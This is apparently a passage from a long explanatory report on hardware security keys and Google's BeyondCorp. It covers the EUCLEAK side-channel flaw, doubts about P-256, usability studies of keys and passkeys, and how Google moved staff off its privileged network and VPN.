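To use this against an employee, an attacker would first steal the account password, for instance by phishing. The attacker would then take the security key without the employee noticing, open its plastic case, and record the chip for a few minutes while triggering logins. After returning the security key, the attacker would calculate the private key and could log in as the employee until somebody revoked the credential. The calculation took Roche about 24 hours, but he thought better software could do it in under an hour.

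The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche also used an oscilloscope worth about another €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have worked. Returning the key in good condition may be harder. When a colleague opened several models without much care, some of them broke.

NinjaLab had carried out a similar attack in 2021, extracting a private key from Google's own Titan security key, which used a different company's chip. The attacker needed the device for about 10 hours, long enough that the owner might well notice it was missing.

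The Infineon flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, even though the chips and library went through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels of an international security scheme. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* listed its iShield Key 1 series among the other affected products. Roche also found the weakness in Infineon's Trusted Platform Modules. A laptop may keep the private key for its BeyondCorp certificate in such a chip, so someone with physical access to the laptop might be able to copy its identity as well.

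Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the problem moderate. If a credential always requires user verification, the attacker needs the PIN or fingerprint as well as the key. Yubico advised customers to keep hold of their keys and deregister a lost one promptly. It also suggested shorter sessions, which make employees use their keys more often and so notice sooner when one is missing.

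An attacker who uses the flaw to extract a YubiKey's attestation key can also build a fake device that passes as a genuine YubiKey to employers that rely on attestation. All the devices in a batch share that key, so an employer that stops trusting the key must also reject every genuine device in the batch.

Both Yubico and NinjaLab concluded that using an affected key is still safer than using none. That is right for almost everyone, since an attacker can send a phishing email to thousands of people at once but has to steal their keys one at a time. It is less reassuring for the few employees whom a foreign intelligence service might follow, so they should have keys with the corrected software.

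### The second assumption: nobody can forge a signature

A mathematical break would be worse than a leaking chip, because an attacker could calculate a private key from its public key without touching the device. The 2016 design uses ECDSA with an elliptic curve called P-256, which Lang and colleagues chose because many small devices supported it. They described it as offering 128-bit security, which means the best known attack would take roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform.

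That estimate is now in doubt. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, they did not name any algorithm, but said the weaknesses are mathematical, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards use newer algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics.

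Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. Its advisory told them to look for several older methods, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic libraries, inferred that 256-bit curves, including P-256, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

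Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, was more cautious. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure.

Other evidence favors Valsorda's reading. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reported that in March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that certify websites. It also relayed a comment from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said he had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken but did not know the details. On 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) summarized a New York Times report that the flaw was in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography. This evidence does not publicly establish that anyone can forge a security key's signature, or how much computing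 that would take, but organizations should still plan to replace P-256.

Even a practical attack on P-256 would not make ordinary phishing work again. The attacker would need the public key for the real site, and a fake site can't get it by requesting a signature, because the security key doesn't sign a fake site's requests. But websites store public keys and have had little reason to treat them as secret, and Petersson warned that copies may also end up in backups or logs.

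### Replacing the keys

Yubico does not allow firmware updates on its keys, on the grounds that an update could introduce new vulnerabilities. As a result, the corrected software for the EUCLEAK vulnerability came only with new devices in 2024, according to Yubico's *Now available for purchase*. Yubico offered no general replacement program. Existing keys also can't receive new algorithms, so a move to post-quantum signatures will require new keys.

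Security keys that support post-quantum signatures are not yet ready for everyday use. Yubico's *PQC Beta Program* opened on 3 November 2026 with a new YubiKey that supports ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature algorithm. Yubico is offering the key, which has a new chip, for testing, not production. Thiers (2026), in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era*, pointed out that attestation, certificates and the limits of small hardware also complicate the switch to post-quantum algorithms.

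Synced passkeys have an advantage in adopting post-quantum algorithms because their makers can update the software. Belfiore (2026), in *1Password rend ses clés d'accès parées pour les attaques post-quantiques*, reported in October that the password manager 1Password had added ML-DSA passkeys in a new version of its app. Websites must support the algorithm before anyone can use these passkeys.

The website decides which algorithms to accept, so an employer that runs its own login system could have staff register their YubiKeys again using P-384, a larger curve that the NSA advisory did not single out. According to Petersson, YubiKeys support P-384 from firmware 5.6 onward. Staff with older firmware would need new devices. Valsorda thought P-384 might be adequate for now, but only as a stopgap.

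The employer must also remove the old credentials. If an account accepts both an ML-DSA key and a P-256 key, an attacker who can break P-256 will use the older one. A signature answers a single challenge and has no value afterwards, so past logins are not at risk in the way recorded messages are. An employer that replaces its keys before an attack becomes practical therefore loses nothing by having used P-256 until then.

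## Are security keys less work than the methods they replace?

For everyday logins on a computer that supports them, security keys are usually less work than one-time codes. They save little or no work compared with a password that the browser fills in, and they take extra effort to set up and replace. Google's employees already had to use codes, so they stood to gain more than people who had only used a password.

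### What Google measured

Lang and colleagues timed employees' logins, including password entry, over an arbitrary two-day period when some staff had keys and others still used codes. Logins with a key took markedly less time. They plotted the averages on a chart but did not state them in seconds. According to CyberScoop's *After study, Google gives keysticks two thumbs up*, Google's white paper on the deployment reported that keys cut login time by nearly two-thirds compared with codes sent by text message. Most staff probably saved less time than that, because their codes came from the USB device, which typed them automatically.

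The old device also worked at a touch, but the new one was faster. Lang and colleagues suggested that the keys' size helped. Most employees received a tiny key designed to stay in the USB port, so they didn't have to find it and plug it in. The new keys also removed some steps, because employees using the old device had to click on the right box in the form, touch the device, then press Enter or click a button. With a security key, the browser passes the response straight to the page, which can submit the form by itself.

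The key's calculations add almost no delay. In tests of three commercial models, the two Yubico keys each signed a login in 192 milliseconds and the third took 660.

Codes also failed more often than keys. In the period that Lang and colleagues examined, 3% of logins with codes failed, and no logins with keys did. At that rate, someone who logs in with a code four times a day would have a failed login about every eight working days.

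Google tracked support requests from July 2014 to November 2015, as staff switched from codes to keys. The number of requests per employee rose slightly as the keys spread, then fell. Codes led to more requests than keys throughout the period. Google's support organization estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year.

Spread over 50,000 employees, that saving of 5,000 hours would be only six minutes each per year. Faster logins could matter more to staff, since saving five seconds on each of four logins a day adds up to more than an hour over a working year.

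Google provided one key for each computer, or about two per employee. Each cost about the same as the old USB device, so the company spent more on hardware in total. Lang and colleagues judged that the gains in productivity and support were worth the extra cost.

### How reliable are Google's figures?

Lang and colleagues worked for Google and had designed the keys, so they had reasons to want the deployment to look successful. Their evidence that staff liked the keys was unsolicited praise, so we can learn little from it about unhappy employees who didn't write in.

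Lang and colleagues' two-day sample also gave extra weight to people who log in often, who they acknowledged would be the most practiced with either method. In *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods*, Reese, Smith and colleagues followed 72 people for two weeks and found that login times with security keys fell with practice. A new employee would therefore probably be slower than Google's averages suggest.

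Lang and colleagues argued that the comparison was still fair because Google asked both groups for a second factor equally often. But Google didn't assign the keys at random. If the first employees to switch were more enthusiastic or better with computers, they might have logged in faster with any method. Google's consumer data have a similar weakness. Keys were faster than codes from text messages or phone apps, but only for customers who had chosen to use a key.

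Google's figure of zero failures may partly reflect what its servers could record. *From TOTPs to Security Keys* (Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, 2025), a later study at a German company, found that the operating system handled failed attempts with a key, so they never appeared in the company's login records. A mistyped code, by contrast, does reach the server. Lang and colleagues did not explain how they counted failures, so they may have missed some.

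The support data are harder to interpret. Google changed its support system during the rollout and did not collect data on incidents involving keys for part of that time. Lang and colleagues also divided the incidents by the total number of employees rather than the number using each method. Few people had keys in 2014, so few could report problems with them.

The end of the period is more informative because the vast majority of staff had switched to keys by then, yet codes still caused more incidents than keys did. If nine in ten employees were using keys, codes would have caused at least nine times as many incidents per user. The people still using codes may have had unusually difficult setups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

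Google's data give good reason to think that keys were less trouble than codes for its staff, but they don't show precisely how much time another company would save.

### Compared with a code or a password?

Lassak and colleagues tested security keys with 34 employees of a mid-sized German IT company in April and May 2024. For one week, the employees logged in as usual with a password and a code, which most of them got from a phone app. They then used a security key for four weeks. The key replaced both the password and the code, so employees had to unlock it. They used a PIN for two weeks and a fingerprint for the other two, in random order.

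| Login method | Logins recorded | Average time | Employees' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and code | 59 | 21.6 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| Key with PIN | 128 | 19.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Key with fingerprint | 156 | 16.5 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

The differences in measured time were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), so they may be due to chance. But employees thought a key with a PIN saved them almost 12 seconds, when the measured saving was only 2 seconds.

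They also liked the keys much more. Only 21% were satisfied with the password and code, compared with 59% for a key with a PIN and 70% for a key with a fingerprint. On a standard 100-point usability scale, the average score rose from 60 to 84.

Employees' complaints about codes help explain why the keys felt faster. To get a code, they had to find their phone, unlock it, open the app and sometimes scroll through a long list of accounts. One employee had 30 logins to search. Touching a key may feel like less work even if it takes nearly as long.

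Some of the improvement may have come from novelty, since the employees were volunteers and all used codes before the keys. The researcher who interviewed them also worked at the company, which could have made them more polite about the keys.

One of the main advantages of Google's keys was that staff could leave a tiny one in each computer, although they still had to enter a password. The German employees didn't think it was practical to leave a key in the USB port, because it might break when they carried the laptop. Ten of them raised concerns about taking the key between home and the office.

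Logging in with a key takes longer than logging in with a password alone. At the German company, logins that required no second factor, such as those to its intranet, took 7.5 seconds on average, less than half as long as logins with either type of key.

Some people will avoid a key if they can use a faster method. In *You still use the password after all* (2020), Farke, Lorenz and colleagues gave keys to employees of a small software company in Bochum, Germany. For four weeks, eight employees could log in to a web application with either a password or a key protected by a PIN. They used the key for only 67 of 287 logins. The browser filled in the password for 141 of the others, and the employee typed or pasted it for the remaining 79.

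The browser's method was faster because it took as little as one click. With the key, an employee had to click a button, enter the PIN and touch the key, even if it was already plugged in. One employee said the key would make a real difference if it only needed a touch.

The Bochum study was small, and it probably made keys look less popular than they would be in normal use. The employees tested the keys mainly on a server that half of them used less than the company's main one, and some of their browsers did not yet fully support the technology. They could also go back to passwords at any time. However, these limitations don't affect the number of steps in each login, and the browser would still require fewer today.

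These results are consistent with Google's because Google's keys replaced a code and left the password in place, while the keys in Bochum replaced a password that the browser often entered automatically. A company that already requires codes can expect its staff to welcome keys, but if it requires only passwords, switching to keys gives them more to do.

Passkeys stored on a phone or laptop may reduce that extra work, because users don't have to carry a separate device. Google reported in *making authentication faster than ever* (2023) that consumers took an average of 14.9 seconds to sign in with a passkey and 30.4 seconds with a password. The data came from a sample of about 100 million in March and April 2023. Google was promoting passkeys at the time, and the consumers who had adopted them may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

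Businesses in the US and UK also reported that passkeys improved productivity and the experience of logging in, according to the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkey Deployment in the Enterprise* (2025). But the alliance exists to promote this technology, and companies' impressions are weaker evidence than timed logins.

The number of logins can matter more than the method. At the German company, 12 employees complained that they had to log in several times a day because many services did not share a login. The keys made this more confusing, since some services accepted them and others still required a password and code. Six employees preferred the keys but wanted to return to codes so that they could log in the same way everywhere. Staff at Google had less of this trouble because one central system handled logins for all internal applications.

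### Setting up a key

People have much more trouble setting up a key than using one. Seamons's *Yubikey Usability Study* tested setup and use in separate studies. In the first, participants tried to set up a YubiKey for Google, Facebook and Windows 10. Most managed it easily for Google, which guided them through the steps, but fewer than half succeeded with Facebook or Windows. In the second, people used a YubiKey with the same three services for a month. They generally liked it and rated its usability highly.

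Instructions can make the problem worse. In the first round of tests by Sanchari Das and colleagues, nobody could register a Yubico key without guidance. *Two-Factor Authentication, Usable or Not?* (2018), Black Hat's summary of their conference talk, describes how a demonstration website confused people, who kept practicing the registration steps there without realizing that they hadn't registered the key with a real account.

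The researchers sent Yubico a list of suggested improvements. Indiana University reported that a second round of tests a year later found marked gains in usability, but it was unclear whether people had become more willing to use the key. One objection in *A Qualitative Study on Usability and Acceptability of Yubico Security Key* (Das, Russo and colleagues, 2017) was that the key didn't simplify logging in, because users still needed their passwords, and better instructions can't solve that problem.

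An employer can do much of the setup work for its staff. Farke and colleagues held a one-hour workshop to demonstrate the key and help employees register it. Two employees still mentioned the time needed to set up an account as an obstacle, and one put it at five to ten minutes. That is little time for one account that someone uses every day, but more of a burden for someone with 40 accounts, as one employee in the study had.

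Larger companies have to repeat this work across many offices and systems. Lassak, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Why Aren’t We Using Passkeys?*, conducted 28 interviews with security managers, companies that sell login systems and experts on the FIDO standards. About half of the interviewees had experience of deploying the technology. Their reports varied widely:

- A fashion company's satisfaction ratings rose to a level it had last seen ten years earlier, but its IT department had to give staff a lot of help with registration.
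- At another organization, no more than 65% of staff had adopted the new logins after a year. Its security chief blamed distrust of the employer and technical faults that had locked some people out of their accounts.
- A telecommunications company found that some employees wouldn't use keys until it made them mandatory.

Each account came from people responsible for security, not from a survey of the workforce, but they still suggest that a company can't count on convenience alone to persuade everyone. Farke and colleagues recommended that organizations require keys. They were following *It's Not Actually That Horrible* (Colnago, Devlin and colleagues, 2018), which studied the adoption of two-factor logins at a university and suggested requiring them.

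### Lost keys and forgotten PINs

A code from a phone app has one clear advantage because people rarely go anywhere without their phones. A security key is easier to forget because it has no other use. One employee at the German company left their key behind and couldn't open the intranet. Another spent five minutes looking for theirs, which would cancel out the time saved over dozens of logins.

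Many people worry about losing access to their accounts before they have any trouble. Camp (2018), in *Why Dont People Use Two Factor*, reported that this fear was a reason for opposing keys. Participants cared more about being able to get into their accounts than about keeping other people out.

Google provided a key for each computer, which would have reduced the risk because a second key could serve as a backup. A spare takes little effort from day to day, but someone has to buy and register it.

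Restoring access can be awkward for companies without spare keys. Some organizations in Lassak and colleagues' interviews sent a one-time code to a colleague chosen in advance, who passed it on in person or over the phone. This doesn't work if the colleague is unavailable. An attacker could also impersonate the employee and ask for the code.

Passwordless keys add the problem of forgotten PINs. Some employees at the German company forgot theirs soon after they started using fingerprints, and had to reset the key and then get help to recover their accounts. The key would also erase its credentials after eight wrong guesses, which protects against thieves but can lock out an owner who has forgotten the PIN.

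Many companies have no established procedure for dealing with these problems. Kepkowski and colleagues consulted 118 professionals for *Challenges with Passwordless FIDO2 in an Enterprise Setting* (2023) and identified the lack of a standard recovery process as a major difficulty. Others were high costs, a shortage of expertise and no built-in way for one person to delegate access to another.

### Phones, remote desktops and command-line tools

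Keys save the most effort when an employee uses one computer and works mostly in a browser. Google's staff were well placed to benefit because most of their internal applications ran in a browser.

A key that works on a laptop may not fit a phone. One employee at the German company couldn't use a key with an iPhone because the key had the older, larger type of USB plug. Some keys can connect wirelessly, but not all laptops support this. Even on laptops, six employees were short of USB ports because they also needed them for devices such as a mouse, keyboard or headset.

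The operating system can add steps that an employer can't remove. Ten of the German employees complained that they had to choose a login method in a window every time they logged in, even when they had only one. They couldn't set the key as the default.

Older software may not accept keys. Eight people interviewed for *Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?* mentioned this problem in, for example, warehouse software and industrial machine controllers. The German company's VPN also couldn't use the new login system, so employees working remotely had to log in to the VPN separately.

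Remote desktops also create a difficulty, because the employee plugs the key into a laptop while the browser that needs the signature runs on another computer. The remote desktop software has to pass the request to the laptop and return the key's response. If it can't, the employee needs another way to log in.

Engineers also do a lot of work outside the browser. Many control remote computers with SSH, a command-line program that has its own system of cryptographic keys. These keys are difficult to use correctly. In tests reported in *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), people took more than 21 minutes on average to complete a task with ordinary SSH keys. With a new system based on passkeys, they took less than 6 minutes and were more likely to succeed.

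The researchers were testing their own system, and the times covered a whole task, not a single login. Their results show that passkeys could make SSH easier to learn, but not that an experienced engineer would save time each day. Once an ordinary SSH key is in place, the engineer may be able to log in without doing anything else, so touching a security key would add a step. An automated program that connects to other machines overnight has nobody to touch the key, so it needs a different kind of credential.

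## How did Google move its staff off the VPN, and who stayed behind?

Google moved a computer off the privileged network once the computer's traffic showed that its user could work without that network. An automated version of this process moved more than half of the company's computers within a year. The thousands of staff who stayed behind relied on programs that the access proxy couldn't handle, often for critical work such as financial operations and physical security. Google had put some of them on the VPN, which BeyondCorp set out to replace. It did not report moving the staff who stayed behind off the privileged network until June 2023.

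Google had to close both the privileged network and the VPN because both gave direct access to servers. Employees needed neither once all their applications worked through the proxy, but anyone with even one program that required a direct connection still needed the privileged network in the office and the VPN at home.

### Building the new network first

Peck and colleagues built the unprivileged network with all its restrictions in place, then moved computers onto it in stages. They rejected the alternative of blocking direct access to one server after another on Google's old network because it would have been hard to coordinate and more likely to interrupt people's work.

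To do this, Google needed a quick way to assign each computer to a network. It installed certificates on the computers and set up a central server to make the assignments for the office network. Engineers first had the server reproduce the existing assignments, compared its results with the real ones, and gave it control when few differences remained. Google could then move a laptop to another network by changing its entry in a database. This groundwork took years, and it was several more before the server could use the trust tiers from the device inventory.

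Google moved its applications separately. Ward and Beyer described three stages for each one:

1. Staff connect directly from the privileged network, and use the VPN from anywhere else.
2. Staff still connect directly from the privileged network, but use the proxy from anywhere else.
3. Staff use the proxy everywhere.

The second stage let remote staff use the proxy without changing anything for people on the old office network. Peck and colleagues reported that the effort of using and supporting the VPN fell sharply as a result. They roughly estimated that the productivity gain easily outweighed the cost of BeyondCorp, but did not publish the calculation.

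### Testing each computer before moving it

Google first sampled traffic from every network switch in the company and compared it with the new network's rules. This gave engineers a ranked list of the traffic those rules would block, which they could trace to particular users, devices and tasks. The analysis also revealed services that Google had supposedly shut down, which Osborn and colleagues describe as still running "with no clear purpose".

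Samples can miss a program that somebody uses only occasionally. Google therefore installed a simulator on every computer that used its network, to check all of the computer's traffic against the new rules. In logging mode, the simulator recorded traffic that broke the rules but let it through. In enforcement mode, it blocked that traffic. Ward and Beyer set out how a computer qualified to move:

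1. Google chose a group of candidates by job, type of work or location.
2. The simulator ran in logging mode. It identified the computers for which the new rules would have allowed more than 99.9% of traffic over 30 consecutive days.
3. If the figure for that period was above 99.99%, Google turned on enforcement mode. A user who ran into trouble could switch back to logging.
4. After 30 days of successful enforcement, Google recorded the result in the device inventory.
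5. The next time the computer connected in the office, the network could assign it to the unprivileged network.

If a laptop made 100,000 connections in a month, for example, fewer than 100 could break the rules at the first threshold and fewer than 10 at the second. The process took at least 60 days, but it could still miss a program that the finance department used once a quarter.

Enforcing the rules on the laptop made mistakes easier to correct, because users could turn off the simulator's enforcement themselves. If the office network blocked something important, support staff had to diagnose the problem and change the laptop's network assignment, which took time. But an intruder who controlled the laptop could presumably turn off the enforcement too, so Google ultimately enforced the rules in the network equipment, where users and intruders couldn't tamper with them.

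The simulator also gave Google a central record of the services that people's computers contacted. Peck and colleagues say they analyzed this record under "appropriate privacy constraints" but do not describe them.

### Fixing the programs that failed

Browser applications could go behind the proxy, but other programs needed different solutions:

| Type of program | Google's solution |
|---|---|
| Browser application | Access proxy |
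| Command-line tool that uses web protocols but can't present a device certificate | A small program on the laptop that adds the certificate and passes the request to the access proxy |
| Program that needs a single connection to a server | An SSH tunnel through an intermediate machine |
| Program that uses many or unpredictable connections, or can't tolerate delay | An encrypted tunnel that leads only to the services the program needs |

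Like a VPN, the encrypted tunnel carries traffic that the proxy can't. But BeyondCorp checks the user and device before opening the tunnel, and the tunnel doesn't give access to the rest of the network.

Shared file servers were a larger problem, because many staff kept their files on them and their protocols lacked strong encryption and authentication. Google moved people's personal folders onto their own computers, with automatic backup to the cloud, and replaced most other uses with Google Drive or similar services. Computer-aided design programs depended so heavily on the old servers that their users had to wait for a special solution.

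Osborn and colleagues pressed the teams that ran each service to make these changes. An employee who used an incompatible program could keep working on the privileged network while the program's owners fixed it. Faults that employees couldn't correct therefore didn't stop their work, but their move off that network depended on another team finding time for the fix.

### Moving everyone by default

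Once the browser applications were behind the proxy, Google began analyzing, checking and moving computers automatically. Within a year, it had moved more than half of them.

Two weaknesses in the process added to the migration work, and they mattered more as the numbers rose. Google had no traffic records for new computers, so each one started on the privileged network. People who had not yet moved could also adopt more programs that depended on that network.

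In response, Google stopped requiring evidence that a user would succeed on the unprivileged network before moving them. It assumed they would and moved all computers, one site at a time, except those of users whose jobs involved a program that still needed the old network.

Google began with a small trial close to the project team, then expanded to places where it had trained local support technicians. It left riskier work and more distant sites until later. Google emailed employees the date of their move, its likely effects and where to get help. Anyone facing a business-critical deadline could postpone the move on an internal website. The company also ran a publicity campaign, with laptop stickers and open office hours.

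Osborn and colleagues found that too much publicity tended to make employees who disliked change overestimate its effects and ask for exemptions they didn't need, while others got so many messages that they learned to ignore the important ones.

### How much trouble did the move cause?

BeyondCorp initially accounted for 0.8% of the issues that Google's technical support staff handled. Peck and colleagues reported that this share had fallen to 0.3% by the summer of 2017, even though the number of people affected had grown. BeyondCorp had also caused 30% fewer support issues than similar large changes to Google's internal systems.

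These figures are good evidence that the migration didn't overwhelm the support staff, but weaker evidence about how much trouble it caused employees. Google had built tools that let people solve problems without contacting support, and the figures don't include time spent on those tools. Peck and colleagues also didn't identify the changes they used for comparison.

More importantly, the support figures cover only the easier cases, because the people most likely to have trouble had not moved. An engineer whose design program couldn't work on the new network, for example, had an exception and so had no reason to report a problem. An organization that tried to move everyone at once should expect worse results.

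### Explaining 12 million refusals a day

*BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the access proxy refused about 12 million web requests a day. That would be about 140 a day for each of Google's roughly 85,000 staff, so many of the requests probably came from background software or from outsiders who had found the proxy on the public internet.

Even so, Google couldn't rely on people to explain the refusals. An experienced engineer might need several minutes to find the cause of one refusal because the decision drew on many systems. If 1% of refusals needed an explanation and each took three minutes, the work would take 6,000 hours a day.

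Osborn and colleagues wrote that as exceptions accumulated, the reason for being refused access became less obvious. Two engineers with similar laptops might get different results because only one had an exception.

Google built an internal website, the access-denied portal, to explain why a request was refused. When the proxy refuses to let an engineer open an application, the error page has a button that sends the details of the request to the portal. The portal then repeats the checks, using current information instead of stored copies. If a check fails because the laptop isn't trusted, the portal queries the system that assigns trust to find out why. It keeps tracing the problem until it finds a cause the engineer can act on. If the engineer isn't in the right group, for instance, the portal shows the group's name and links to the page for requesting membership.

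Support technicians could use the portal to look up any employee or device. Employees could also check their own devices before a trip or a demonstration. If Google had wrongly downgraded a laptop, the employee could sometimes open the diagnosis on a phone that was still trusted.

The same explanations could show an attacker with a stolen login exactly which group or device an application requires. Google therefore kept the portal separate from the public proxy and adjusted the detail to the user and device. In the most sensitive cases, the portal showed only an instruction to contact support, where a technician would confirm the user's identity before looking up the reason.

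Some connections failed for reasons unrelated to permissions. Each laptop had a Chrome extension that directed traffic to the proxy and showed a green icon when the connection was good. In a hotel or airport, the network's login page could stop the extension from working. The extension detected this and advised the user to turn it off until they had logged in. It couldn't detect an attempt to reach a home printer, because the internet connection was working normally. Google put the instructions for that case on the error page.

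Anyone could turn the proxy off through the extension, according to *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* (Saltonstall, 2017). This only let the laptop communicate directly with other things. The internal applications were still behind the proxy, so the access rules still applied to them.

Google now wants to ask for more evidence in many cases where it would have refused access. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a successor to BeyondCorp that can require a written reason, a touch of the security key or a manager's approval before granting a doubtful request.

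### Withdrawing the VPN

Many new employees asked the support desk for VPN access as soon as they arrived at Google, because they had needed it in earlier jobs and assumed they would need it again. The designers of BeyondCorp had expected staff to open their applications from home, find that they worked and forget about the VPN.

Google added a short explanation to the training for new employees, telling them that they could already work from anywhere if the extension's icon was green, without describing the technology. Escobedo and colleagues reported that this "virtually eliminated" confusion and support requests about remote access among new staff.

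People could still ask for the VPN through a website, which first reminded them to try their applications without it. Google then checked whether those who had it were using it for anything that required it:

1. If an employee went 45 days without using the VPN for a service that BeyondCorp couldn't provide, Google sent an email. It explained that their access would expire in 30 days.
2. If the employee used such a service during that time, they kept their access.
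3. Otherwise, Google sent a reminder seven days before the deadline, then withdrew access.

The process took at least 75 days. Google had been gentler in 2014. Ward and Beyer wrote that Google removed VPN access from people who had stopped using it, but only "strongly encouraged" active users to give it up if the proxy could handle all their work.

The automatic rule worked well against habit because it depended on what people did, not on what they thought they needed. But an employee who needed the VPN for one old program kept VPN access for everything else too. Escobedo and colleagues expected that withdrawing unneeded access would eventually let Google turn the VPN off, but Google also needed a replacement for every program that still used it.

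### Who stayed behind?

In 2014 Ward and Beyer predicted that a "long tail" of work would take longer to move. Gonçalves and three co-authors described the remaining programs in an article dated 5 June 2023. Some couldn't present a device certificate, some needed direct connections to many servers, and some accepted only computers with particular network addresses. Others worked through the proxy, but too slowly to be useful.

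Some of these programs had many users even though no team at Google officially supported them. They had "accidentally worked" because the privileged network allowed so much. They were especially hard to replace because nobody had the job of replacing them.

Google had too many employees to review each exception request by hand, so it let full-time employees grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of programs known to be incompatible. Temporary workers and vendors had to ask through their managers. In the earlier process that Ward and Beyer described in 2014, employees needed the correct level of approval to get an exception. Under the later system, Google approved the list, but employees apparently didn't have to prove that they used the program they chose. Support teams could also ask for new groups as new kinds of work appeared.

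Google made a second type of exception in the network itself. It let any company device on the unprivileged network connect directly to:

- printers
- other machines on the corporate network through SSH, mainly for work that moved a lot of data
- the chat servers that Google's reliability engineers used in emergencies.

These openings applied to everyone on the network, including people who did not need them. An intruder on an employee's laptop could therefore try to reach the same machines. The intruder would normally still have to log in, but the openings kept some of the access that BeyondCorp aimed to remove.

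After most staff had moved, management support for the remaining work faded. Solutions for the difficult programs were underfunded, and Google switched off the system that had analyzed traffic to find those programs. The number of people with exceptions then grew. They fell into broad groups, each with dozens to thousands of users, and the BeyondCorp team knew less and less about what those users needed.

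Early success may have slowed the rest of the migration. Replacing a program for a few dozen people takes about as much effort as moving half the fleet, but attracts little attention. The remaining users also worked in many different departments, so no single executive could order them all to move.

### Earlier assurances about exceptions

Google's earlier accounts had suggested that exceptions were under firm control:

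| Account | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Osborn and colleagues, 2016 | Software enforced an owner and an expiry date for each exception |
| Peck and colleagues, 2017 | Google made a temporary opening in the network only if the service had a "concrete plan" to replace it |
| Google, June 2019 | The project regularly confirmed that it still had support from the company's leaders |
| Gonçalves, 2023 | Exceptions lasted much longer than expected, openings often had no clear executive owner, and management support had faded |

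These accounts contradict each other less directly than they may seem to. Osborn and colleagues described exceptions for services, whose owners had to fix them. Many of the later exceptions belonged to users, who couldn't fix the program they depended on. Google may have enforced expiry dates on the exceptions for services but not on those for users.

The 2017 assurance covered openings in the network, so it is harder to reconcile with what followed. A service could have had a genuine plan when Google made the opening, then lost the staff or money to carry it out. Peck and colleagues described a policy that required a plan, but they mentioned no date on which the opening would close even if the plan was unfinished.

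Similarly, Google may have been right in its June 2019 post that its leaders still valued BeyondCorp. Leaders can support a project in principle while underfunding its last and least visible part. The post advised other companies to expect exceptions "at least in the early stages", but Google's own exceptions lasted well beyond those stages.

Gonçalves concluded from the experience that exceptions should "at a minimum, expire and require renewal", and that each should have a team responsible for it. Where network records allow, a company can also end an exception automatically if nobody uses it. Google knew how to do this, because it had used a similar rule to withdraw the VPN in 2017. The advice is the strongest evidence that Google did not apply the same discipline to all its exceptions from the start.

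Google had been more candid about some limits in October 2019, in the last of its four posts on BeyondCorp. It wrote that some privileged networking would "likely always be required" to maintain the network and give staff emergency access (Google, 2019). An engineer repairing a failed network may be unable to use a proxy that depends on that network.

### Why staff went back to the VPN

The privileged network existed only in Google's offices, so it became useless to the people who still needed it when the offices closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some could control their office computers from home, but others had no suitable equipment and needed another way to reach their servers.

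The VPN was familiar and already available around the world. During 2020 and 2021, many support teams worked with Google's security staff to adapt the VPN's rules to their programs. In return, Google withdrew the teams' access to the privileged network and required them to keep using the VPN after they returned to the office.

At about the same time, Google was promoting BeyondCorp to other companies as a way to work from home. *Keep your teams working safely with BeyondCorp Remote Access* (Potti and Srinivas, 2020) announced a product for this in April. Google itself still used the VPN for programs that an access proxy couldn't handle, so even the company that invented BeyondCorp could not rely on it for all remote work, though this doesn't show that the product failed.

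Gonçalves called the VPN a "compromise" because it still trusted users partly based on the network they were on. But it improved on the privileged network, because Google could limit the types of traffic each VPN policy allowed and knew who was responsible for each policy. Moving people to the VPN also stopped new programs from depending on the privileged network without anyone noticing.

### Moving the remaining staff

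Google developed a more restrictive type of VPN for programs that needed direct connections. It checks the user and device through BeyondCorp and connects each user only to a fixed set of servers. An employee who needs a licensing server for a design program can reach that server but not the payroll system. This VPN is still less transparent than a proxy that can inspect each web request, and Gonçalves warned that companies could come to trust such a network much as they had trusted the old one.

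Google closed each of the three openings differently. It moved printing to an outside cloud service and sent SSH connections through a purpose-built proxy. It moved the emergency chat servers to the infrastructure that runs its public services, where trusted computers could reach them through the access proxy. Engineers had to make sure the chat would still work in the kinds of disaster it was meant for.

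For the remaining users, the BeyondCorp team worked with one support group at a time. They learned how the group worked, tested a replacement, and announced a date months in advance. They then moved the users over several days. Anyone who ran into trouble could opt out until a set expiry date, but had to describe the program they needed and, if possible, name somebody who supported it. Google could therefore use each opt-out to find a problem it had missed, which it couldn't easily do with the old exceptions.

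The team didn't have enough people to do this for every small group. Some groups received only a deadline and the chance to book a short consultation. Groups could ask senior managers for more time, and several got it. Larger groups whose programs had no official support used the same process to find a team that would take responsibility for those programs. Gonçalves recommended that if no team will support a program, executives should either pay for the work or stop people from using the program.

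Some specialized work still depended on the ordinary VPN in June 2023. Gonçalves did not say how many people still used it or when Google would move them off it.

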